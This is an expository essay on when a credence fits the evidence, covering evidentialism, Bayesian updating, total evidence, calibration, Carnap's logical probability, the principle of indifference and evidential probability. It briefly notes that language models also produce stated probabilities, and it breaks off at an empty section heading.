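# When a credence fits the evidence, and whether stated probabilities do

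## What does it mean for a credence to fit the evidence?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A person who is 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny has a credence of 0.9 in that proposition. Credences capture differences that the word "believes" leaves out. Most people believe both that they are alive and that they will be alive next month, but they are surer of the first. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, ask whether a person's credence is the right one for her to have, given her evidence. If it is, the credence fits that evidence.

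Language models now produce such numbers too. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it answers questions by making such predictions one after another. If a user asks one how likely it is to rain tomorrow, it may answer "90%". That figure is a stated probability, which is a number that a person or system gives in words or figures, whether or not it reflects a credence. The terms used to judge stated probabilities come from work on human confidence.

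### Credences and the rules of probability

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. Titelbaum explains in *Precise Credences* that this definition fails because some people bet differently from one day to the next, which makes it hard to say which credence they have. Philosophers now tend to treat betting as one of several signs of a credence. Most of them also think the number describes how strongly a person believes something and is not part of what she believes. A child, for example, can be surer that the dog is in the garden than that it is in the house without having the concept of probability.

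The most widely accepted standard for credences is a set of three axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. No credence is below 0. Any logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", gets 1. And if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent.

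The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who breaks the rules of probability, with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will then have spent $105 to collect $100, whether or not the proposition is true. The argument's weak point is the step from credence to betting, since someone who hates gambling might be very confident and still refuse the ticket. Some philosophers therefore appeal to accuracy instead, arguing that for any set of credences that breaks the rules, there is another set that is closer to the truth overall, whatever the facts turn out to be.

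The axioms govern credences at a single time. To see how credences should change, take Aafira, a character from Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, who forecasts the weather from her past experience of it. Suppose that one afternoon, before she has seen the evening sky, she spreads her confidence over four possibilities like this (the figures are only for illustration):

| | Sunny tomorrow | Not sunny tomorrow |
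|---|---|---|
| Clear this evening | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cloudy this evening | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Her credence in a sunny day tomorrow is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and her credence in a clear evening is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. Her conditional credence in sun given a clear evening is the confidence she would have in sun on the supposition that the evening is clear. The usual formula divides her credence that both are true by her credence in the supposition:

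c(sun | clear) = c(sun and clear) / c(clear) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

In the evening, she learns that the sky is clear and nothing else. Conditionalization is the rule that her new credence in any proposition should equal her old credence in it given what she has learned, so her credence in sun rises from 0.60 (her prior) to 0.90 (her posterior). In the table, she sets the "cloudy" row to zero and doubles each entry in the "clear" row so that the row sums to 1. She multiplies both entries by the same factor because both possibilities include a clear evening, so learning that it is clear gives her no reason to change the nine-to-one ratio between them.

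Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Her credence in a clear evening given sun tomorrow is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Multiplying that by her prior of 0.60 for sun and dividing by her credence of 0.50 in a clear evening again gives 0.90. Nobody disputes the theorem, but as Titelbaum notes, there is dispute over whether people ought to revise their credences by conditionalizing.

One reason to doubt the rule is that it treats learning as becoming certain of some proposition, and a lot of experience isn't like that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey imagined someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before she looks, her credences are 0.30 for green, 0.30 for blue and 0.40 for violet. Afterwards they are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and there may be no sentence that captures exactly what she saw. Jeffrey's generalized rule takes her new colour credences as input, keeps her credences conditional on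 each colour unchanged, and calculates her other credences from these.

Neither version of the rule determines what the starting numbers should be. Someone whose "clear" row read 0.05 and 0.45 could follow every rule so far and still be only 10% confident of sun after the same clear evening. If nine out of ten such evenings in her experience had been followed by a sunny day, that 10% would fit her evidence badly, even though her credences were coherent.

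### Feldman and Conee's thesis

The standard modern statement of the idea that attitudes should fit the evidence comes from *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985). It holds that an attitude toward a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if having that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. Feldman and Conee had in mind belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment. A person looking at a green lawn in daylight has evidence that fits believing there is something green in front of her. The taste of sugar fits disbelief that sugar is sour. Everyone's evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even is equally balanced, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment.

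Feldman and Conee extend their thesis to credences in a footnote. If beliefs come in varying strengths, they write, then the greater the preponderance of evidence, the stronger the attitude that fits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* traces this idea back to David Hume, whose wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". In terms of credences, the thesis says that a credence of 0.9 in a proposition is justified for someone exactly when 0.9 fits the evidence she has. Suspending judgment about the ducks becomes a credence of 0.5.

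The footnote only orders degrees of confidence, though, without giving a scale. It implies that nine sunny days out of ten call for more confidence than seven out of ten, but it doesn't determine whether nine out of ten call for 0.9 or 0.85. This vagueness is not a problem for a theory of all-or-nothing belief, which needs only a threshold, such as the standard "more likely true than not". But a theory of credence has to specify a number, or at least a range.

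Whether a credence fits the evidence also depends on what counts as evidence the person has. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith objected with the case of a headstrong young physicist who presents a theory and is so taken with his own success that he fails to hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith holds that the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if the physicist really never noticed the objection, his evidence is the same as before the talk, and so the same attitude fits it. He may lack intellectual integrity, but that is a judgment about his character. Readers who think he should be less confident are probably judging how he inquires, which is reasonable but a separate question from whether his confidence fits the evidence he has.

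A credence can fit the evidence even when holding it would do the person harm. In an example from John Heil, Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman, but she would be better off not believing it, because the belief would lead to a divorce she does not want. Her evidence still supports some degree of belief.

### Three questions the thesis leaves open

Feldman and Conee admit in another footnote that their thesis is hard to apply in some cases. According to Comesaña's *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, a full version of the thesis would need to explain what kinds of thing can be evidence, what it takes for a person to have evidence, and what it is for a body of evidence to fit an attitude.

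On what evidence is, Feldman and Conee count both beliefs and sensory experiences, while others admit only facts that the person knows.

Which credence fits a person's evidence depends on what counts as *having* evidence, as a case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Fifteen years ago a man heard from a reliable source that one newscaster, Mick Stuppagin, nearly always gets his reports wrong. The memory is still stored, but he cannot now recall it, and he has good reason to think that most newscasters are reliable. The fitting credence in Stuppagin's report tonight is low if everything in the man's memory counts as evidence he has, but high if only what he can readily bring to mind counts.

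Evidentialists have less to offer on what fit consists in. One version of the view, which Comesaña describes as at least inspired by Feldman and Conee, treats fit as a basic fact that nothing further explains. He objects that this leaves evidentialists with little to say about why a given body of evidence fits one attitude and not another. Reliabilists, who tie justification to how often a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, promise an explanation, though their theory has its own problems. Feldman and Conee say that evidence which justifies a belief makes it "epistemically probable" that the belief is true, but they concede that there may be no fully satisfying analysis of that sort of probability. This is the most pressing of the three gaps for credences, because even if everyone agreed on what Aafira's evidence was and that she had it, they would still need an account of fit to get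 from the evidence to 0.9.

### Why the evidence has to be total

It is widely agreed that a credence must fit all of a person's evidence, not just part of it. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls numbered 1 to 100, half of them white and half black. A man who hasn't been told which are which draws a ball and sees that it is number 73 and white. He then ignores the colour and sets his credence that ball 73 is white at 0.5, because half the balls are white. Pettigrew takes this case from Weng Hong Tang, who used it to repair his own theory of justified credence. Everything the man relied on is true and does support 0.5, but he has also seen the colour, and the number and colour together support a credence close to 1.

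A correct calculation from true premises can give the wrong number because, as Hempel (1981) explains in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, a probability of this kind relates a hypothesis to a stated body of evidence. For example, today's meteorological data might give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.75. In a deductive argument with true premises, one can drop the premises and assert the conclusion. But from "rain has probability 0.75 on these data" and the truth of the data, one cannot conclude that rain has probability 0.75 without reference to the data. Similarly, ball 73 has a 0.5 probability of being white given the numeral, and a probability near 1 given the numeral and the colour. These statements are compatible, and neither is enough to determine which number the man should adopt.

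Hempel's earlier paper, *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), gives an example in which two arguments with true premises make opposite forecasts. John Jones has a streptococcus infection and receives penicillin. Almost all such patients recover quickly, so he seems almost certain to do so. But Jones also belongs to another, admittedly contrived, class in which almost nobody recovers quickly.

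Under the requirement of total evidence, a person's credence should match the support from all her evidence that bears on the proposition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the requirement in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he assigned it to the methodology of induction, which concerns how to use inductive probabilities. Conditionalization includes the same requirement, because the proposition a person updates on must represent everything she has learned. If Aafira also heard a storm warning on the radio but updated only on the clear sky, she would correctly calculate 0.9, but that credence would be too high.

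Anyone who judges a stated probability therefore has to specify the information to judge it against, called its evidence base. For a person, the natural choice is her total evidence.

### Having the right number for the right reason

In Pettigrew's original example, Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira bases her credence on today's weather and on her experience that about nine in ten days following a day like this one were sunny. Halim bases his on wishful thinking, because he really likes the sun. Pettigrew says that Aafira's credence seems justified and Halim's does not, even though they are equally confident.

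Suppose Halim has seen the same weather as Aafira and remembers it equally well. Then his evidence supports a credence of 0.9, so he has propositional justification for it. He would have this justification whatever his reasons for the credence, and even if he didn't hold it. He lacks doxastic justification, which also requires him to hold the credence because of that evidence. If Halim instead knows nothing about the local weather, he has neither kind of justification, and his agreement with Aafira is a coincidence.

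Feldman and Conee account for this with a second notion, well-foundedness. An attitude is well-founded when it is justified and the person bases it on evidence that fits it, provided that no larger part of her evidence fails to fit it. The proviso is meant to exclude attitudes based on a convenient portion of what the person knows.

For credences the proviso is too crude, as Pettigrew shows with a case aimed at a similar clause in Tang's theory. One listener is told that a die is fair, that the number rolled is less than 4, and that it is greater than 1. A second is told that the die is fair and that the number is 2 or 3. Both ignore everything except the die's fairness and assign 0.5 to an even number. Their total evidence is equivalent, and it supports 0.5. But the first listener also has an intermediate body of evidence, "fair and less than 4", on which the probability of an even number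 is only 1/3. Under the clause, then, the first listener's credence fails and the second's passes. This looks arbitrary, since both ignored the same information and reached the right number by luck.

Pettigrew's remedy is to make doxastic justification depend only on the evidence a credence is based on, and propositional justification only on the total evidence. On that usage, the man with ball 73 is doxastically justified in his credence of 0.5, because the numeral he relied on supports it. Most writers use the term more strictly and would not call a credence doxastically justified if the total evidence counted against it. The stricter usage is better for asking about fit, because it does not call the man's mistaken credence justified.

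### Fit, truth, coherence, calibration and faithfulness

Fit is easily confused with other qualities one might want in a probability, and Aafira's forecast is enough to distinguish them. Her 0.9 fits her evidence because about nine in ten days like this one turned out sunny and she has no other evidence.

Suppose it rains. Her credence was far from the truth, but it still fitted the evidence she had the evening before.

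Coherence requires only that her credences agree with one another, so if she gives 0.9 to sun tomorrow, she must give 0.1 to no sun. Credences of 0.1 in sun and 0.9 in no sun would be just as coherent, but they would fit her experience very badly.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies over many cases. If Aafira is calibrated, about 90% of the days she calls 90% likely to be sunny are sunny. A neighbour who never looks up and says "60%" every evening is also perfectly calibrated if 60% of days in the town are sunny. But tonight the sky is clear and he has the same experience of the weather as Aafira, so 60% is too low for the evidence he has.

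A stated probability is faithful when it matches the internal confidence behind it. If Aafira tells a friend "70%" because she doesn't want the blame for a ruined picnic, her statement is unfaithful, but her credence still fits the evidence. Halim's "90%" is faithful. If a language model prints "90%" after processing the same weather records, its number fits those records whether or not the model has any internal confidence for the number to match.

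## How much confidence does a given body of evidence support?

Most attempts to supply the numbers missing from Feldman and Conee's thesis come from confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy of science that studies how evidence bears on a hypothesis without proving or refuting it. In this field, "confirms" can mean either that the evidence makes a hypothesis probable or only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before.

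### Total and incremental support

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test for it is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't. A woman picked at random from the population tests positive, and nobody knows anything else relevant about her.

Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of these test positive. Of the 99,900 who don't have it, 4,995 also test positive. So 99 of the 5,094 positive results come from people with the disease, and the probability that she has it is about 2%.

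Using odds separates the test's contribution from the probability she had the disease before it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a positive result if she has the disease, divided by its probability if she doesn't. Here it is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8. Before the test, her odds of having the disease were 1 to 999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 19.8 to 999, or roughly 1 to 50, which is again about 2%.

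The positive result therefore gives the disease a lot of incremental support, since it raises the odds almost twentyfold. But the total support for the disease, which Carnap called its "firmness", is still very low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) uses rare diseases to make this distinction, and adds that a positive result counts against the hypothesis that the patient is healthy but leaves it highly probable. In this example, the probability that she is healthy falls from 99.9% to 98.1%.

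A credence fits the evidence when it matches the support that all the evidence gives, so the woman should be about 2% confident that she has the disease. If she says "95%" because the test is wrong about only 5% of healthy people, she has mistaken the strength of one piece of evidence for the probability given all of it. If the test's errors are independent, a second positive result would raise the probability to 28% and a third to 89%.

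Philosophers disagree about how to measure incremental support, and the disagreement changes which evidence counts as stronger. Compare the woman with a patient whose doctor already thought the disease as likely as not, and suppose the test works equally well on both:

| | Prior | Posterior | Posterior minus prior | Posterior divided by prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman picked at random | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
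| Doctor's patient | 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.452 | 1.9 | 19.8 |

The result supports the disease hypothesis far more in the patient's case if support is measured by the difference between posterior and prior, but far more in the woman's if it is measured by their ratio. Measured by the likelihood ratio, the support is equal. Each measure has had defenders, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is some consensus against the simple ratio of posterior to prior. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether a credence fits the evidence, because it doesn't change the posteriors.

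Incremental support still matters for checking how someone reasons. The psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed a forensic psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, but would also have treated a denial as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. Guilt might be more probable than not after either answer, but the two answers cannot both raise its probability, because the prior is an average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer was.

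In the disease case, the prior came from a known frequency in the population. Most questions have no known frequency to use, so a theory of how much confidence evidence supports needs another source for the prior.

### Carnap's logical probability

Rudolf Carnap hoped to get it from logic. If some premises entail a conclusion, anyone can establish this by examining the sentences, without knowing anything further about the world. Carnap wanted a weaker relation of the same sort, the degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h. His method was to list every way the world could be, give each a weight, and define the support as the weight of the cases where h and e are both true divided by the weight of the cases where e is true:

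c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) works through a language with only one property and three individuals. Let the property be "sunny" and the individuals be three days. A complete account of which days are sunny is a state description, and there are eight of them. Accounts that differ only in *which* days are sunny, and agree on how many, belong to the same structure description, and there are four of those. One could give the eight state descriptions equal weight. Or one could give the four structure descriptions equal weight and divide each one's share among its members:

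| Days 1, 2 and 3 | Structure description | Weight if state descriptions are equal | Weight if structure descriptions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, sunny, sunny | All sunny | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Sunny, sunny, not | Two sunny | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Sunny, not, sunny | Two sunny | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Not, sunny, sunny | Two sunny | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Sunny, not, not | One sunny | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Not, sunny, not | One sunny | 1/8 | 1/12 |
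| Not, not, sunny | One sunny | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Not, not, not | None sunny | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two days are sunny. Only the first two rows are still possible, and the third day is sunny in just one of them. With equal weight on state descriptions, the support for a sunny third day is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. It was also 1/2 before any observations, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand sunny days. With equal weight on structure descriptions, the support is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. It starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one sunny day, so the second weighting allows learning from experience.

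Carnap preferred the second weighting because he thought the only significant differences between individuals are differences in their qualities, so swapping the names of two days should not create a new possibility that counts equally. But infinitely many other weightings also allow learning from experience, and Carnap could say only that his was simple and natural.

He later replaced the single weighting with a whole family of them. Suppose each individual belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and s_j of the s individuals observed so far belong to kind j. Then the support for the next one's belonging to kind j is

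(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

where λ (lambda) is a positive number. Carnap derived the formula for more than two kinds, but it can serve for two as well. It works as if the thinker had begun with λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds. With two kinds and λ = 2, two sunny days out of two give (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, the same as before. As λ grows, real observations count for less, and in the limit the answer stays at 1/2 whatever happens.

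The formula shows how much Aafira's forecast had to leave unsaid. Suppose she has seen ten days like this one and nine turned out sunny. Her credence should be about 0.90 with λ close to 0, 0.83 with λ = 2, 0.70 with λ = 10, and 0.54 with λ = 100. If she has instead seen 1,000 such days and 900 turned out sunny, the first three figures all round to 0.90 and the last is 0.86. So λ matters a great deal only when someone has a short record of similar cases.

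Logic doesn't determine λ. A person with a low λ jumps to conclusions and a person with a high one learns slowly, and which of them does better depends on how regular the world is. Whatever the value of λ, if the universe contains infinitely many individuals, a universal generalization about them, such as "all ravens are black", always has probability 0 on finite evidence. With λ = 2, someone who has seen 99 ravens, all black, should be 99% confident that the next one is black, but only 50% confident that the next 100 all are, and 1% confident that the next 9,900 all are. The figure keeps falling towards 0 as the number of ravens grows. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because scientists do seem to confirm laws that cover infinitely many cases.

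Nelson Goodman found a more basic problem than the choice of λ. He defined "grue" so that it applies to things first examined before some future time T if they are green, and to everything else if it is blue. Suppose that every emerald is either green or blue, and that people have examined ten so far and found them all green. With λ = 2 and a language that sorts emeralds into green and blue, the probability that an emerald first examined after T will be green is 11/12. But the ten emeralds were also all grue. In a language that sorts emeralds into grue and not grue, the probability that an emerald first examined after T will be grue is 11/12, and such an emerald is grue only if it is blue. The same evidence and formula therefore give green a probability of 11/12 in one language and 1/12 in the other.

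The definition of "grue" mentions a time at which things switch, but that alone doesn't justify banning the word as unnatural. Water is a natural kind if anything is, and it switches from solid to liquid at 0 degrees Celsius. Bayesians respond instead that ten green emeralds confirm "all emeralds are green" more strongly than "all emeralds are grue" as long as the first hypothesis was more probable to begin with. This is true, but it puts the preference for green into the prior, and Carnap had hoped logic would make such preferences unnecessary. Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists also add and drop predicates as they go, so Carnap's numbers would change with every revision of the language.

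### Indifference and the cube factory

Both of Carnap's weightings begin by dividing confidence equally among some set of possibilities, which is a much older idea. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. John Maynard Keynes, who had doubts about the idea, named it the "principle of indifference". Under this principle, if someone knows of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, they are equally probable relative to what she knows. If a prize is behind one of three doors and there is no clue about which, it would be strange not to give each door a probability of 1/3.

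A harder case is a factory that makes cubes, where all anyone knows is that the sides are at most a metre long. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre? Lengths from 0 to 1/2 metre and from 1/2 to 1 metre seem equally possible, so the answer is 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most half a metre exactly when each face has an area of at most a quarter of a square metre. If equal ranges of area are equally possible, the answer is 1/4. Such a cube also has a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so if equal ranges of volume are equally possible, the answer is 1/8. All three calculations use the same information, but no one can coherently hold more than one of the answers.

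The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems where a person's knowledge is the same. His method identifies the changes to the description that leave the problem essentially the same, then looks for an assignment of probabilities that stays the same under all of them. In some problems exactly one assignment does, and the method gives an answer, but this is not guaranteed in general.

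Physics gives a reason to doubt that thought alone could choose the right way to divide up the possibilities. Take two particles, each of which can be in a left or a right state. If we treat the four arrangements of labelled particles as equally probable, the probability that the particles are in different states is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and treating those as equally probable makes it 1/3. These two policies correspond to Carnap's equal weights on state descriptions and on structure descriptions, respectively. It took experiments to discover that photons behave in the second way and that electrons follow a third pattern, in which no two share a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles behave in the first way.

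The principle is safest when we have independent reason to treat the alternatives alike, as with the doors. In the cube factory, information about the machinery could provide one. If a worker sets the side length by turning a dial at random, we should spread our confidence evenly over length, but the original puzzle doesn't include that evidence about the factory.

### Deferring to known chances

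The evidence often includes information about physical chances, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a year. David Lewis proposed that a rational person's initial credence in a proposition, given that its chance is x, should be x. He named this the Principal Principle. Someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads.

Lewis limited the principle to people who have no "inadmissible" evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the outcome without bearing on its chance. If someone has seen the coin land heads, she should be certain of heads even though she knows the chance was 50%. This is another application of the requirement of total evidence. The man who saw that ball 73 was white also had inadmissible evidence.

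A person who is unsure of the chance can average the possible chances, weighting each by her confidence in it. If she thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, her credence in heads should be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The principle doesn't determine how she should divide her confidence between the two chances.

Jon Williamson, a philosopher at the University of Kent, addresses that gap with his objective Bayesianism. The university's *Objective Bayesianism* sets out its three norms. First, a person's credences should obey the axioms of probability. Second, if her evidence establishes that the chances lie in some set, her credences should lie in that set or between its members. Third, her credences should otherwise equivocate, meaning they should come close to 0 or 1 only as far as the first two norms force them to.

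These norms give a different number from Lewis's for the coin. If the evidence establishes only that the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.8, the second norm allows any credence from 0.5 to 0.8, and equivocation selects 0.5. One defence of such caution is that it minimizes the worst expected loss a person could suffer by acting on her credences, but it can look excessive. Suppose Aafira's records establish that the chance of sun after a clear evening is between 0.80 and 0.95, and most of the data point to about 0.90. Equivocation ignores where the data are concentrated and puts her credence at 0.80.

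Wilde and Williamson (2015) use the norms in *Bayesianism and Information* to sort Bayesians into three groups. Strict subjectivists accept only the first norm, "empirically based" subjectivists add the second, and objective Bayesians accept all three. Jon Williamson also disagrees with most Bayesians in all three groups about how credences should change. A Mathematical Association of America review of his 2010 book quotes him as defending an objective Bayesianism "that is not updated by conditionalization".

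The reason is a problem that Carnap's first weighting also had. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and equivocates will treat every sequence of heads and tails as equally probable. If she then conditionalizes, she will remain 50% confident of heads on the next toss even after a hundred heads in a row, just as equal weight on state descriptions left the third day at 1/2. On Jon Williamson's view, she instead works out her credences afresh from all her evidence. The hundred heads establish that the coin's chance of heads is high, and the second norm then requires her to be confident of heads. So his approach allows learning from experience, but the learning happens when someone judges what the data establish about chances, and the three norms give no rule for making that judgment.

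### Evidential probability

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher who is not part of Jon Williamson's project, thinks there is a fact about how probable a hypothesis is on a body of evidence, even if logic cannot determine it. In a criminal investigation, for example, the evidence might point strongly to one suspect, whatever the detectives thought. He calls this evidential probability. It also differs from physical chance, since present evidence might make a proposed law of nature very improbable even though the law is true and its chance is 1.

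Timothy Williamson's theory starts from a probability distribution P, which he describes as measuring "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The evidential probability of h for someone is then P(h | e), where e is her total evidence, which Williamson identifies with everything she knows. Unlike Carnap's weights, P depends on what sentences mean as well as on their form, so it can treat "green" and "grue" differently. But Williamson declines to explain how anyone could find out the values of P. He thinks it is sometimes best to theorize with a vague but powerful notion and let it become clearer through use.

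Timothy Williamson argues against a natural definition of evidential probability as the credence that a perfectly rational agent would have if she had the same evidence (reported in Climenhaga 2023, *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*). Let T be a logical truth so complicated that hardly anyone could understand it, and let E be evidence that makes it very probable that nobody has much confidence in T. Since T is a logical truth, its probability is 1 on any evidence, so on E it is very probable that *T is true and nobody has much confidence in T*. But a perfectly rational agent would be confident of T, and would therefore never be confident that nobody is. She could not have a high credence in the conjunction, even though it is highly probable on E.

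The philosopher Anna-Maria Eder defends the connection between evidential probability and ideal credence, and offers several ways to understand it. In one reply, she defines the probability of A on B as the credence that a person *ought* to have in A if B is her evidence. This definition doesn't require an ideal agent to have E as evidence, because an ordinary person could have it. I see a problem with the definition only when the ordinary person actually has the credence she ought to have.

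If she became confident of the whole conjunction, she would be confident of T, and that confidence would make the second half false.

T also causes problems for ordinary thinkers. Sturgeon's *When Epistemic Models Misfire* starts from the assumption that a person's credence in h should equal the evidential probability of h on her total evidence, and describes three cases where this seems to demand too much. She would have to be certain of a logical truth that would take days to understand. She would have to give a credence of 0 to the claim that a fair coin will land heads on all of infinitely many tosses, although it might. And if her evidence includes the claim that there is a dog in front of her, she would have to be certain that the dog is there, although she could be misperceiving.

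Sturgeon explains the first case by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Ideally rational people would be certain of every logical truth, but everyday rationality requires only what people can achieve by reflecting and checking. The same distinction applies to whether some digit of π that nobody has computed is a 7. The ideal credence is 0 or 1, but 0.1 is sensible for a person with no time to compute the digit. Anyone judging whether a credence fits the evidence therefore has to decide how much reasoning to expect of the thinker.

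Some philosophers doubt that there are evidential probabilities at all. Frank Ramsey said of Keynes's version that he could not perceive the supposed relations between propositions, and that people who claimed to perceive them disagreed. Climenhaga answers that this complaint counts at most against relations of pure logic that anyone can see by reflection, and degrees of support might exist without being like that. The best reason to believe in them would be that ordinary reasoning makes no sense without them, and Climenhaga argues for this from a problem about evidence that people already have.

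### Old evidence and degrees of support

Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and physicists regard the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble agreeing with the physicists. If a scientist is already certain of the evidence e, her credence in e is 1, so her credence in the theory given e equals her credence in the theory. So e gives the theory no incremental support on the usual definition, which requires the first credence to be higher than the second.

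One answer is that the scientist did learn something new: that the theory implies the anomaly. But coherent credences already give every logical truth a credence of 1, so representing someone as learning one takes a special and disputed model. The answer also doesn't explain why physicists count Mercury's behaviour itself as evidence for Einstein's theory. Other Bayesians, such as Colin Howson, compare the scientist's actual credence with the credence she would have had if she hadn't known about the anomaly. Another answer is that the theory and its rivals give the anomaly fixed probabilities, which don't depend on whether anyone has observed it.

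Climenhaga shows that this problem can also cause errors in calculating total support, not just incremental support, so it matters for fit. Suppose Clark enters a room with an urn of three balls, each black or white. He draws a white ball and puts it back. He then learns that someone tossed a coin to choose this urn from two, one with two black balls and one white, the other with one black and two white. How confident should he be that he has the mostly black urn?

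Each urn had a probability of 1/2 from the coin toss. The probability of drawing white is 1/3 from the mostly black urn and 2/3 from the other. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the mostly black urn is

(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3

Nobody would dispute this answer. But the 1/3 and 2/3 in the formula cannot be Clark's credences, because when he first thinks about the two urns he already knows that he drew a white ball. His credence in having drawn it is 1 given either urn, which makes the formula give 1/2. They aren't his earlier credences either, since he had never considered the two urns before. Perhaps they are the credences he *would* have had if he had considered every possibility at the start of his life. To test this suggestion, Climenhaga invents Ernest, whose life began in an urn and who knew that he had come out holding a white ball before he had any credences.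 Ernest can make the same calculation, even though he was never uncertain about the ball's color.

Climenhaga's last case is aimed at ideal agents. Conrad learns that God drew a ball from one of two such urns and created conscious life only if the ball was white. Since Conrad knows that conscious life exists, he concludes that the probability that the ball came from the mostly black urn is 1/3. No agent could ever have been uncertain whether anything is conscious, so the figures in his calculation can't be an ideal agent's credences given her evidence.

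Climenhaga concludes from these cases that the probabilities people reason about are degrees of support. These are relations between propositions, and they hold regardless of what anyone believes or the order in which they learn things. For example, "the urn has two black balls and one white" supports "the ball drawn is white" to degree 1/3, whether or not someone has looked at the ball. Clark's case is persuasive against the view that these probabilities are actual credences. Conrad's case is weaker, because some philosophers and physicists deny that the existence of conscious observers can confirm anything, and Climenhaga replies that the figures of 1/3 and 2/3 are obviously right. A defender of ideal credences could also imagine a reasoner with no evidence, although Climenhaga doubts that such a reasoner could have every thought the theory requires.

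Climenhaga's view explains what kind of thing a number like 1/3 is, but it leaves open whether degrees of support are precise and whether there is only one correct set of them. In the urn cases, the contents of the urns make the number easy to see, but he doesn't offer a general method for finding it when it is harder to see.

### Support through explanation

Detectives and doctors usually ask what would explain the evidence rather than count possibilities, and some philosophers define fit in terms of explanation too. Syndicate's *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, a symposium on a 2014 book by Kevin McCain, summarizes his version. A belief fits a person's evidence if it is part of the best explanation available to her of why she has that evidence, or if it follows logically from that explanation. Someone who seems to see two birds and two squirrels on the deck is justified in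 believing that there are four animals there, because the best explanation of her experience is that the two birds and two squirrels are there, and it follows that there are four animals.

This is a theory of belief, and Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson argue in the symposium that it gives the wrong results once probabilities are considered. Suppose there are three possible explanations of the evidence, with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. Proposition p is true on the first and false on the other two. The best explanation includes p, but p is only 34% probable, so a person should not believe it. McCain can reply that an explanation has to be good enough as well as best. He has more difficulty explaining why someone may believe that p is *false*, which is 66% probable, when no single good explanation accounts for that probability. If there were a hundred explanations of nearly equal probability,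 and only the most probable one included p, then p would almost certainly be false.

Cutter and Swenson propose that a person's credence in p should be the sum, over all the competing explanations, of how strongly each supports p multiplied by how good the explanation is. If the better of two explanations has a probability of 60% and makes p 40% probable, it contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The worse one, with a probability of 40%, contributes nothing if it rules p out and 0.4 if it guarantees p, so the credence should be 0.24 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The best explanation is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the credence alone.

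McCain replies that the objection fails and that it does matter which explanation is best. He may be able to defend this for all-or-nothing belief, but a credence requires the sum. Cutter and Swenson acknowledge that the sum is an ordinary theorem of probability restated in explanatory terms. They assume that an explanation's goodness, in the relevant sense, equals the credence one should have in it. Explanationists who want a number must therefore say how simplicity, scope and the like yield 34% for one explanation and 33% for another.

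### What each criterion needs to give a number

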